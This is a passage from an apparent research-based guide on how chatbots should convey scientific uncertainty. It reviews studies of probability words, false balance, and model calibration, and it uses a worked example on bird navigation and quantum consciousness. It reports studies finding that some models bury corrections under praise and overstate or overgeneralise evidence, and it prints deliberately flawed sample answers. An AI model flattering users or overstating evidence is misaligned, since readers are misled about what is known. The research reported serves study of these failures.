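Kent's remedy was a fixed vocabulary of five terms: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). He had started with eleven, but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway. He reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted writers to use it without modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct". Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought his definitions gave language a false precision. Kent conceded that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully he wrote.

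The hedges that scientists use most are among those that readers interpret least consistently. The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* reports a survey in which intelligence analysts and policy officials put numbers on such words. These are some of the analysts' answers:

| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| May | 50% | 73% |
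| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Suggests | 60% | 58% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Indicates that | 70% | 51% |

If readers of science take "may" to mean about 50%, the word understates established facts and oversells speculative claims. Such readers would take the cautious-sounding sentence "Consciousness may arise from quantum collapse" to mean that the claim is about as likely as not, when its probability is probably below 5%.

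"Possible" is even vaguer. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used it for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also took it to mean a higher probability when the outcome was more serious, for example deafness rather than insomnia, even when both were equally common. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, according to several reviews, each person interprets such words fairly consistently but people differ widely from one another, so the chatbot using them consistently would not solve the problem.

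Official definitions of "likely" also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales, which define it as 66–90% (European Food Safety Authority), 66–100% (IPCC) and 60–90% (NATO). American intelligence agencies use 55–80%. A reader who knows one scale could therefore misread a report that uses another.

### Printing the range beside the word

The IPCC defines its likelihood terms in a table, but readers seldom have the table in front of them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers what the panel's authors meant by the terms in 13 sentences, most taken directly from its 2007 report. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open the table, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

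| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading without a printed range | Median reading with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a printed range, the typical volunteer did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing the range helped, but 41% of estimates still fell outside the official definition, down from 53%.

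The sentences' wording may have caused some of the trouble with the negative terms. The researchers produced four of the six "unlikely" and "very unlikely" sentences by reversing positive ones, so volunteers had to interpret phrases such as "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". But Wintle, Fraser and colleagues used statements from American intelligence reports in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) and again found that people read "unlikely" least consistently.

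Wintle and colleagues tested four formats on 924 people, mostly Australians. They asked each person for the lowest and highest probability the authors might have meant, and measured how much that range overlapped with the official range.

| Format | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% |
| Definition appears when the reader points at the word | 40% |
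| Range in brackets after the word | 66% |

Only about half of the people who had a link or a pop-up definition used it. A chatbot should therefore put the numerical range in the sentence itself rather than in a glossary. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) also notes that the research unanimously criticises using probability words alone.

In these experiments, volunteers who saw "likely (55–80%)" had to say what the authors meant by "likely", so they could copy the answer. The results show that a printed range helps people understand what a writer is claiming, but not that they believe it or use it well.

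Readers notice how wide a range is. When Budescu and colleagues printed narrower ranges, volunteers' own ranges for "very likely" shrank from 23 percentage points to 11. Writing "30–70%" for the Cry4a compass therefore shows readers how uncertain the estimate is, which "50%" would not. The ends of the range should be round numbers because, as Ulmer and colleagues explain, people treat multiples of five as approximate, whereas a number like 52 implies precision. Writing "31–68%" would suggest a calculation that nobody has made.

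A range also reduces the influence of a word's positive or negative slant. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would help as when told its effect was "quite uncertain". Another group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. A chatbot could therefore make the Cry4a compass sound more or less appealing without changing its estimate.

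### Single-word hedges, stated limitations and ranges

A writer can express doubt about the xenon experiment with a single word ("Nuclear spin may alter anaesthesia"), a stated limitation ("The only evidence is one study of 80 mice") or a numerical range. "May" signals doubt without giving a reason. The limitation gives the reason, and readers can work out from it what further evidence would help. A range can show how probable the claim is, which the other two don't.

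Stating a limitation in plain words helps some readers, according to parallel trials in the United States and Norway. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, analysed answers from 995 people who had read a summary of a real experiment on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. The summary described the certainty of the evidence in everyday language, in the standard GRADE wording or not at all, and either included a margin of error or left it out. The evidence justified being "more unsure than sure", and these are the shares of readers who chose that answer:

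| Version of the summary | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| No statement about certainty | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 42% |
| Plain wording | 37% | 53% |
| Plain wording and a margin of error | 28% | 37% |

Plain wording worked best, although about half the Norwegians and most of the Americans who saw it still chose a wrong answer. It also raised the share of Americans who agreed that not enough was known to be sure, from 67% to 89%. Most Norwegians already agreed, so there was little room for improvement.

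Adding a margin of error to the plain wording made understanding worse, because more readers concluded that the evidence was "very unsure". Only 27% of readers who saw the margin picked the statement that matched it, compared with 2% of those who did not see it. So a chatbot that adds a second expression of doubt to a good first one may make readers more doubtful than they should be.

Leaving out the limitation can also mislead readers. Holst and colleagues cite an earlier pair of trials in which people tended to assume that evidence was good unless told otherwise. If a chatbot reports the xenon result without mentioning that the study was small, many readers will probably assume the result is well established.

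### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Scientists, journalists and chatbot developers may be able to admit doubt without losing people's trust. The best-known evidence for this comes from Jakob Jensen, who in 2008 had college students read news articles about cancer research. Students rated both the journalist and the scientist who ran the study as more trustworthy when that scientist discussed the study's limitations, but not when an unaffiliated scientist raised the same doubts. When researchers repeated the experiment with people in shopping malls, the scientist's admission improved only the journalist's credibility.

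*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reviews these experiments and many others. It concludes that communicators can often express uncertainty without losing trust, but some of the results conflict.

| What readers saw | Who expressed the doubt | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations of a cancer study | The scientist who ran it | Higher, or no change, for the scientist |
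| An estimate of long COVID called "of limited significance" | A scientist | Lower for the scientist |
| Conflicting findings on whether red meat causes cancer | Disagreeing researchers or studies | Lower for scientists |
| Uncertainty about a flu outbreak and its vaccine | A health ministry | Lower for the ministry, even with reassurance that uncertainty is normal |
| "May" or "might" in health claims | Various sources | Usually no change |

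Much of the difference seems to come from the type of uncertainty, since people accept limits in a study more readily than contradictions between experts. How strongly the doubt is worded probably matters too. A scientist who calls their own result "of limited significance" has almost withdrawn it, and readers may reasonably wonder why it was reported. The effect of a hedge can also depend on its tone and the audience. In one study, "sort of" made a bad impression where "may" did not, but only on people who scored lower on a test of scientific reasoning.

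The way a writer expresses uncertainty about a statistic can affect how much readers trust it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website. Numerical ranges had only a small effect on trust, while general statements that a figure was uncertain reduced it more. A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), confirmed that readers trusted a figure less with a general statement of uncertainty than with a range. The general statement reduced trust in the source in only one of the follow-up's two studies.

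Giving a range can make people trust the information or its source less. In Holst and colleagues' Norwegian trial, adding a margin of error to a summary that already described its uncertainty made people trust the information less. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study of an acne drug's side effects in which giving a range instead of a single figure made the messenger less credible. A fairly narrow range did not reduce credibility when it came from a local doctor, but it did when it came from a drug company.

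It is less clear how much readers' existing beliefs matter. Van der Bles and colleagues found that prior beliefs affected whether people trusted a fact but not how they reacted to uncertainty about it. A 2025 paper by Dries and colleagues, *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, suggests that prior beliefs do affect that reaction. In another study, stronger expert agreement increased support for a policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who didn't, perhaps because the distrustful group suspected collusion. A believer in quantum consciousness and a sceptic might therefore react differently to the same sentence about expert opinion.

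Admitting doubt can also help preserve trust when later evidence contradicts a claim. Researchers told people about a hypothetical vaccine's efficacy, then gave them evidence that it worked less well than stated. Trust generally fell, but it fell less among people who had first heard that the figure was uncertain. This is especially relevant in frontier science, where new experiments often overturn early results.

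Most of these experiments measured whether trust fell, but not whether the drop was justified. If a reader trusts the xenon result less after learning that it rests on 80 mice, the sentence has worked as intended. For a chatbot, helping people match their trust to the strength of the evidence should be a higher priority than keeping trust high everywhere.

### How models express confidence

Some language models are already good at choosing words for probabilities. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) tested nine models on sets of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods and allergic reactions. The models picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. A perfect score of 1 meant that a model's phrases always rose in step with the underlying numbers and that it used the full range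 of phrases.

GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its phrases were on average within about eight percentage points of their accepted meanings. But it scored only 0.37 for the certainty of the prediction, and no model exceeded 0.40. The models nearly always chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", and giving them the exact figures did not help.

The test was somewhat unfair to the models because they lost marks for never using "completely uncertain". That answer would have been wrong every time, since even the vaguest predictions had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points. When the researchers scored certainty by the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. If the same weakness appears in ordinary answers, a chatbot could describe a 50% estimate based on years of experiments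 in much the same words as a 50% guess.

A model's words may also fail to match its internal confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several signs of confidence in open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that a model assigned internally to the possible answers were the best calibrated, followed by how often it repeated its answer over ten attempts, its verbal hedges, and finally the percentages it stated. Some models reported less than 25% confidence in the answer they chose from four options, although a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

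When the models wrote free-form answers, the internal probabilities were no longer better calibrated than the hedges. The average calibration error was 0.54 for the probabilities and 0.49 for the hedges, both very poor. The test covered only small and medium-sized models, so the best current chatbots may do better.

Terranova and colleagues also asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI seemed in answers containing 560 different expressions. The average reader gave each expression a range 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese readers saw less confidence in the strongest expressions than readers of most other languages did. A scale that works in English may therefore need new wording and further tests on readers before a chatbot can use it in Japanese.

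These results complicate the advice to include numbers. A range helps readers understand what a chatbot means, but the estimate is still bad if the chatbot made the number up. For scientific claims, the chatbot should base the range on the evidence and be able to explain it.

Readers also judge a model's confidence by cues other than its hedges, such as the length of an explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between models' internal confidence and people's confidence in the same answers, which they call the calibration gap. They also measured a discrimination gap, which is how much worse people were than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations increased the overestimate. A detailed account of Orch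 OR might therefore make the theory seem better supported than it is, even if every sentence is accurate.

Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. According to UC Irvine (2025), lead author Mark Steyvers thinks developers could train models to write such explanations. That would work well for factual questions, where internal confidence is often a useful guide, but it would be riskier for open scientific questions, where a model's easy recall of a theory isn't evidence that the theory is true.

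### Phrasings for five evidence grades

The sentences below apply these findings to the five evidence grades. The studies support the form of each sentence, but nobody has tested these sentences on readers. Only the "moderate" example includes a range, because a number for a weak or unsupported claim would depend mostly on the starting probability. Astrology illustrates the last grade because none of the eight claims has been refuted.

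| Evidence grade | Recommended phrasing | Study that supports the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | "Migratory birds orient by the Earth's magnetic field." | In the CIA survey, analysts most often took "may" to mean 50%, so a hedge would understate the evidence. |
| Moderate | "It is about as likely as not (30–70%) that Cry4a is the birds' compass." | Wintle and colleagues found that a range in brackets doubled the overlap with the intended meaning. |
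| Weak | "One study of 80 mice found that nuclear spin alters anaesthesia, which is too little evidence to be sure." | Holst and colleagues found that plain wording helped readers judge how certain the evidence was. |
| Unsupported | "Nobody has shown that quantum states in microtubules change what a neuron does." | Ulmer and colleagues report that "possible" can mean anything from 17% to 89%, so it is better to name the missing evidence. |
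| Refuted | "Researchers have tested astrology's predictions, and they failed." | Budescu and colleagues found that the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean 33% when no range was printed. |

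## Composing the answer without false balance or buried corrections

A chatbot can word every sentence well and still give a misleading answer. If it gives supporters and critics of Orch OR equal space, readers may conclude that scientists are evenly split. If it rejects the argument from birds only after several paragraphs of agreement, readers may not notice the correction. Journalism researchers have studied false balance for decades, but research on buried corrections in chatbots' answers is much newer.

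### False balance in the news

*False balance* means presenting positions as comparably supported when the evidence or expert opinion clearly favours one. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, looked for it in global warming stories in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. They sampled 636 of 3,543 news stories, and 340 of the sampled stories dealt with whether human activity was contributing to the warming.

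| How the story treated human activity as a cause | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Gave it and purely natural causes roughly equal attention | 52.65% |
| Presented both views but emphasised the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Presented both views but emphasised doubts about it | 6.18% |
| Presented only the human contribution | 5.88% |

Boykoff and Boykoff judged that the stories presenting both views but emphasising the human contribution came closest to the science. They objected to giving a small group of sceptics about as much attention as the IPCC, though they didn't want newspapers to ignore the sceptics. They also cite earlier researchers' explanation that reporters quote both sides because they seldom have the time or expertise to check a scientific claim. A chatbot that hasn't examined the evidence could do the same.

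A later experiment measured what readers conclude, which the newspaper study did not. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read claims that vaccines cause autism, claims that they don't, both, or something unrelated. Those who read both were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided. Something similar may have happened in Britain after newspapers covered the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism. *Written Evidence (CVX0016)*, van der Linden's submission to Parliament, cites national surveys in which about half the public thought the evidence was equal on both sides.

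### Telling readers where most of the evidence lies

Journalism scholars often recommend *weight-of-evidence reporting*, in which a reporter can describe a minority view but says where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this remedy under nearly ideal conditions by telling every participant exactly how the experts were split.

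In his first set of experiments, people estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films. Everyone saw how many critics had written positive, mixed and negative reviews. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative. The excerpts made them worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed were good from films that divided them. The effect was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in two versions of the experiment, and 0.59 in a third, where people had to rate each excerpt and so couldn't skip it. In that version, the average estimate for the good films was 84 out of 100 with the excerpts and 89 without them.

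Koehler then showed 393 people how a panel of economists had voted on one of four statements. For example, 93% of the economists agreed and 2% disagreed with a statement about a carbon tax, while 38% agreed and 36% disagreed with one about the minimum wage. Some people also read a comment from each side. The comments made people see less agreement among the economists on the issues where they were nearly unanimous, but made little difference where they were divided. People who read the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the near-unanimous issues to guide government policy.

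These effects were small, explaining about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement and 2% in the answers about policy (partial eta squared of 0.028 and 0.019). Koehler did not test scientific topics, and he mainly measured what participants thought the experts believed rather than what participants believed themselves. Still, his participants saw the exact numbers, which newspaper readers rarely do.

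Stating the consensus can help, even if it doesn't undo all the damage of false balance. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes experiments in which readers gave less weight to climate change deniers when the expert consensus was stated. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, people who read about the consensus were less inclined to believe that vaccines cause autism. The comparison group had only 43 people, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

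Adding more experts to a debate seems to be less effective. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, had 887 students at German universities watch a mock television discussion about a vaccine for a fictitious disease. Either three advocates of vaccination faced three deniers, or five faced one. In some versions the advocates rebutted the deniers' arguments, and in others they stayed silent. Two of the three experiments, with 786 of the students, also tested a general warning about false balance before the discussion. These are the results of those two experiments for the students' attitudes to the vaccine, their intention to get it and their confidence in it:

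| Strategy | Variation explained (partial eta squared) | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| More advocates than deniers | Below 1% | 0 of 6 |
| Warning about false balance | 0.3–3.7% | 5 of 6 |
| Rebutting the deniers' arguments | 5.9–15.4% | 6 of 6 |

This suggests that a chatbot is more useful when it explains why an argument fails than when it lists the people who reject it. It can mention the consensus, but it should also explain, for example, why electron spins in a bird's eye are such weak evidence about microtubules.

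### When both sides belong in the answer

Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 stories on what to do about global warming. They found that 78.20% balanced cautious or voluntary measures against urgent or mandatory ones, and counted this as bias too. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that the newspapers had a problem with false balance, but objects that the study conflates scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. That criticism seems fair, because scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but choosing a policy also involves weighing costs and values.

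Two sides can also belong in an answer to a purely scientific question, such as whether Cry4a is the birds' compass, because competent researchers disagree about it after looking at the same experiments. Mentioning only the successful radio-noise prediction would oversell the idea, and mentioning only the calculated lack of sensitivity would be too dismissive. Koehler's results suggest that presenting both sides does little harm here, since conflicting comments hardly changed people's impression of issues on which experts really were divided.

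The chatbot should say what each side's case is based on, because readers can't judge the dispute from "some scientists disagree" alone. It should also say how far the disagreement extends, since both sides accept that birds have a magnetic sense.

Orch OR has qualified defenders too, but giving both sides equal weight would mislead. A detailed answer can include Hameroff's reply to Tegmark, as long as it adds that even the corrected decoherence time is far shorter than the theory requires.

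### False balance in chatbots' health answers

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 health questions each, ten apiece on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They published the audit in *BMJ Open* in 2026. Two experts on each subject rated the answers using criteria set in advance. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or to harm. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, the scoring focused particularly on false balance between scientific and unscientific claims.

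The experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% judged highly problematic. Those figures cover inaccurate and incomplete answers as well, so they do not show how common false balance was. The chatbots expressed nearly everything confidently and refused to answer only two questions.

Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, reports in ScienceAlert that 32% of the chatbots' answers to open-ended questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed ones. One likely reason is that a request for a list, such as the best supplements for overall health, implies that good answers exist, and a chatbot that simply supplies the list accepts that assumption. The same could happen if someone asked, "Which experiments show that consciousness is quantum?"

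Tiller and colleagues wrote leading questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. They acknowledge that this may have overstated how common bad answers are, but they didn't ask neutral versions for comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. Eickhoff thinks neutral questions would probably produce fewer errors, but points out that most people don't word their health questions carefully. The audit also covered only free versions of the chatbots, which are now almost two years old.

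Eickhoff adds that the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where research is extensive and well organised, although about a quarter of those answers were still problematic. They did worst on nutrition and athletic performance, where there is less rigorous evidence and online advice conflicts, difficulties that quantum biology shares.

### Corrections that readers miss

*Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) reports how AI models respond when users state something false in passing. The researchers turned exam questions into false statements in five languages and tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sometimes they asked directly whether a statement was true. In other prompts, a student asked for search terms or study resources related to it, or a professor asked for papers, so the model had to point out the error without being asked.

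The researchers labelled four kinds of phrase in the answers: explicit refutation ("is false"), indirect pushback ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), praise ("excellent and insightful") and confirmation ("validates your finding"). When users asked for search terms or papers, the models pushed back in 65.3% of answers, but typically fewer than half of those answers contained an explicit refutation. Pushback was mixed with praise or confirmation in 29.4% of all answers to these requests, and in 60.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The praise or confirmation tended to come first. This mixture is partly sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want to hear.

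To see whether readers noticed the corrections, the researchers recruited 300 online workers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each person read five answers of one kind, containing explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. They rated the accuracy of each false statement on a five-point scale before and after reading the answer. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. But even then, most of the final ratings did not call the statement inaccurate:

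| Kind of answer | Final ratings of "inaccurate", English speakers | Final ratings of "inaccurate", German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect pushback | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

Participants may have missed the pushback partly because the answers were long. Answers to students and professors averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback, and much of the rest was technical. Participants also had to pick out search terms they would use, which may have distracted them from whether the statement was true. But these workers had an incentive to read carefully, so ordinary users might miss even more.

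Chinese speakers responded differently. Only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly corrected their beliefs. They may be more used to indirect criticism, but they also reported more education than the other participants, which could also explain the result. It could also be due to chance, because splitting 300 people among three languages and four kinds of answer leaves only about 25 in each group. A developer shouldn't assume that the most direct wording works best in every language, or redesign a Chinese chatbot because of this one result.

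In the same study, starting models' answers with "Wait a minute" made them push back more against false statements. In English, some models then challenged false statements as often as they did when asked directly whether a statement was true. However, some models also began to push back against true statements. A chatbot that does this might wrongly correct a user who says that birds can sense magnetic fields.

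### One question answered three ways

Suppose a reader asks, "Does bird navigation show that consciousness is quantum?" A good answer of about 200 words might be:

> No, bird navigation does not show that consciousness is quantum. Migratory birds do orient by the Earth's magnetic field. In the test tube, Cry4a, a protein found in robins' eyes, responds to magnetic fields through the linked spins of two electrons, which is a quantum effect. This protein is about as likely as not (30–70%) to be the birds' compass. Radio noise disorients birds at the frequencies expected if their compass works this way, but the protein's calculated response to a field as weak as the Earth's is far too small. The best-known quantum theory of consciousness, Orch OR, requires a single quantum state shared by billions of protein molecules in the brain. Nobody has observed such a state or shown that it would produce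 experience. If Cry4a does turn out to be the compass, it will show that one kind of quantum effect can be useful in warm tissue, but electron spins are much better protected from heat than the state Orch OR needs. Further discoveries about birds would barely affect the plausibility of Orch OR, but it would become more plausible if researchers found that shared state in living neurons and showed that disrupting it ended consciousness while the neurons otherwise signalled normally.

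| Sentence beginning | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "No, bird navigation…" | **Verdict.** It rejects the inference from birds without claiming that Orch OR is false. |
| "Migratory birds do…" | **Established part.** The evidence is strong, so there is no hedge. |
| "In the test tube…" | **Established part.** The opening words limit the claim to what researchers measured. |
| "It is about as likely…" | **Support becomes weaker.** The answer moves from a laboratory result to an open question. |
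| "Radio noise disorients…" | **Reasons for the disagreement.** Both sides appear because competent researchers are divided. |
| "The best-known quantum theory…" | **Support drops sharply.** The reader learns that Orch OR needs a different kind of quantum state. |
| "Nobody has observed…" | **Missing evidence.** It names two things the theory still lacks. |
| "If Cry4a does…" | **Rebuttal.** It explains why even a confirmed compass would give Orch OR little support. |
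| "The theory would become…" | **What would change the verdict.** It describes a result that would favour Orch OR over its classical rivals. |
| "Further discoveries…" | **What would not change it.** The reader can use this to judge future headlines about birds. |

The pushback experiment supports the plain "No", but nobody has tested the whole structure of the answer above, which rejects the user's inference and then confirms what is true about birds. The researchers left out answers like it, which combine explicit refutation with affirmation, because the models rarely wrote them. Leaving out the confirmation might make the correction clearer, but some readers would then wrongly reject the bird research too.

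A credulous answer could contain several true details and still mislead:

| Credulous version | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| "What a fascinating question, and you're onto something!" | It praises the user and accepts the inference before considering any evidence. |
| "Birds navigate by quantum effects in their eyes." | It turns an open hypothesis into a fact. |
| "Scientists have found similar effects in the microtubules inside your neurons." | The experiments used purified microtubules under ultraviolet light, and the effects involved light rather than electron spins. |
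| "The Nobel laureate Roger Penrose believes that quantum effects there produce consciousness." | It offers a famous name in place of evidence. Penrose won his prize for work on black holes. |
| "Some researchers are sceptical, but the evidence keeps growing." | It mentions doubt only at the end, gives no reason for it and immediately plays it down. |

The dismissive version reaches the right verdict about birds but gives bad reasons:

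| Dismissive version | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| "No, this is pseudoscience." | It gives a label instead of a reason, and "this" could refer to Orch OR, the bird research or both. |
| "The brain is far too warm and wet for quantum effects." | This blanket rule would exclude the radical-pair compass too. |
| "Birds may have some kind of magnetic sense, but nobody knows how they navigate." | It hedges an established fact and ignores what researchers know about how birds use the sun, the stars and the magnetic field. |
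| "Physicists debunked quantum consciousness years ago." | Tegmark raised a serious objection, but no experiment has refuted Orch OR. |
| "There is no point in looking for it." | It rules out the experiments that could change the verdict. |

The dismissive answer could also backfire. If researchers later confirmed that Cry4a was the compass, readers who remembered the rule about warm, wet tissue would see that it was wrong and might conclude that the chatbot had been wrong about consciousness too.

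## Checking an answer for overstatement

The credulous answer about birds was easy to criticise because almost every sentence contained an obvious mistake. Many overstated answers are harder to catch because their details are true and their citations are real, even though their conclusions go further than the evidence. To find the problem, a reviewer (or the chatbot itself) has to compare the draft with its sources. The most common causes of overstatement leave recognisable signs in the wording, so the reviewer can tell where to look first.

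### Scope lost in summaries

A chatbot that summarises a study can easily leave out who or what the researchers tested. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion.

| Change | Original | Model's summary |
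|---|---|---|
| A specific finding becomes a *generic*, a claim about a whole category | Two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. | Dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. |
| Past tense becomes present | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat. | Coffee "does not significantly increase" it. |
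| A description becomes a recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet to prevent further heart disease. | Doctors should consider the diet as a preferred option. |

Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained many more, and for most models the number rose when the prompt included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

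| Model | Broad conclusions in 100 summaries, plain request | With the request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Overall, the request for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, though the margin of error runs from an 11% increase to a tripling. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, much as people who try not to think of a pink elephant think of one. They also recommend that developers instruct models to report results in the past tense, and they recommend using the least random setting, which reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

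Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full-length medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists describe new research for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. Press officers might have done worse than the specialists, because they have more reason to make a result sound exciting.

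The test takes the original text as the standard, so it cannot show whether a broader conclusion was justified. For example, the present tense in "Robin Cry4a responds to magnetic fields in the test tube" is fine, because the protein would presumably respond again. A generic statement or a change of tense is therefore a reason to check a sentence against its source, not proof of a mistake.

The models are also old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on current ones. The closest follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), asked 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate 18 research conclusions. Laypeople judged generics to be more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. The study measured how models interpret claims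 rather than how they write them, but it suggests that a scientist could write "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" and mean it narrowly, and a chatbot could pass it on as a broader claim.

### Conflict lost between sources

An answer that draws on many documents can go wrong even if it describes each of them correctly. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, use the word *smoothing* for a conclusion that some of the cited evidence supports, but that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. In October they published a method for measuring it in long research reports:

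1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions.
2. For each conclusion, one AI agent searches the cited documents for support. A second, sceptical agent searches the same documents for anything that limits or contradicts it.
3. The system groups the findings by topic, so that evidence about cost, for example, sits beside other evidence about cost.
4. A judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

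Singha Roy and colleagues regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe. They tested seven systems on four sets of questions. These are the results for the largest set.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
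| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions and gave the same score 58% of the time, though their scores were almost always within a point of each other. The judge model agreed with one of them about as well as they agreed with each other. But that person gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge scored that high, so the true rates may be lower. The score also measures only overstatement, so a report that hedged everything could do very well.

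Three kinds of overstatement kept recurring. In *unsupported composition*, a system combines separate findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested. One report recommended three techniques for making AI models faster and claimed that together they would limit delays, but the evidence covered each technique only on its own. In *scope expansion*, a system presents a result from one setting as a general rule. In *premature closure*, a system uses phrases such as "definitively proves" about a question that is still open.

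Chatbots seem more likely to oversimplify when users ask them to pick the better of two explanations. If someone asks whether magnetite or Cry4a better explains the birds' compass, a chatbot may choose one and leave out whatever weakens the case for it. It could also overlook Hore's proposal that the two work together.

Many of the missing qualifications were in pages that the systems had cited without opening. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, so they worked mostly from short search excerpts. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the models the full documents, instructions to match the strength of each claim to its evidence, or both.

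| What the model received | Luna: conclusions scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions can therefore help, even though asking for accuracy did not help in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The models in the later work were newer, and their instructions were about matching claims to evidence, whereas the earlier prompt only warned against mistakes. The instructions worked best when the models had the whole text.

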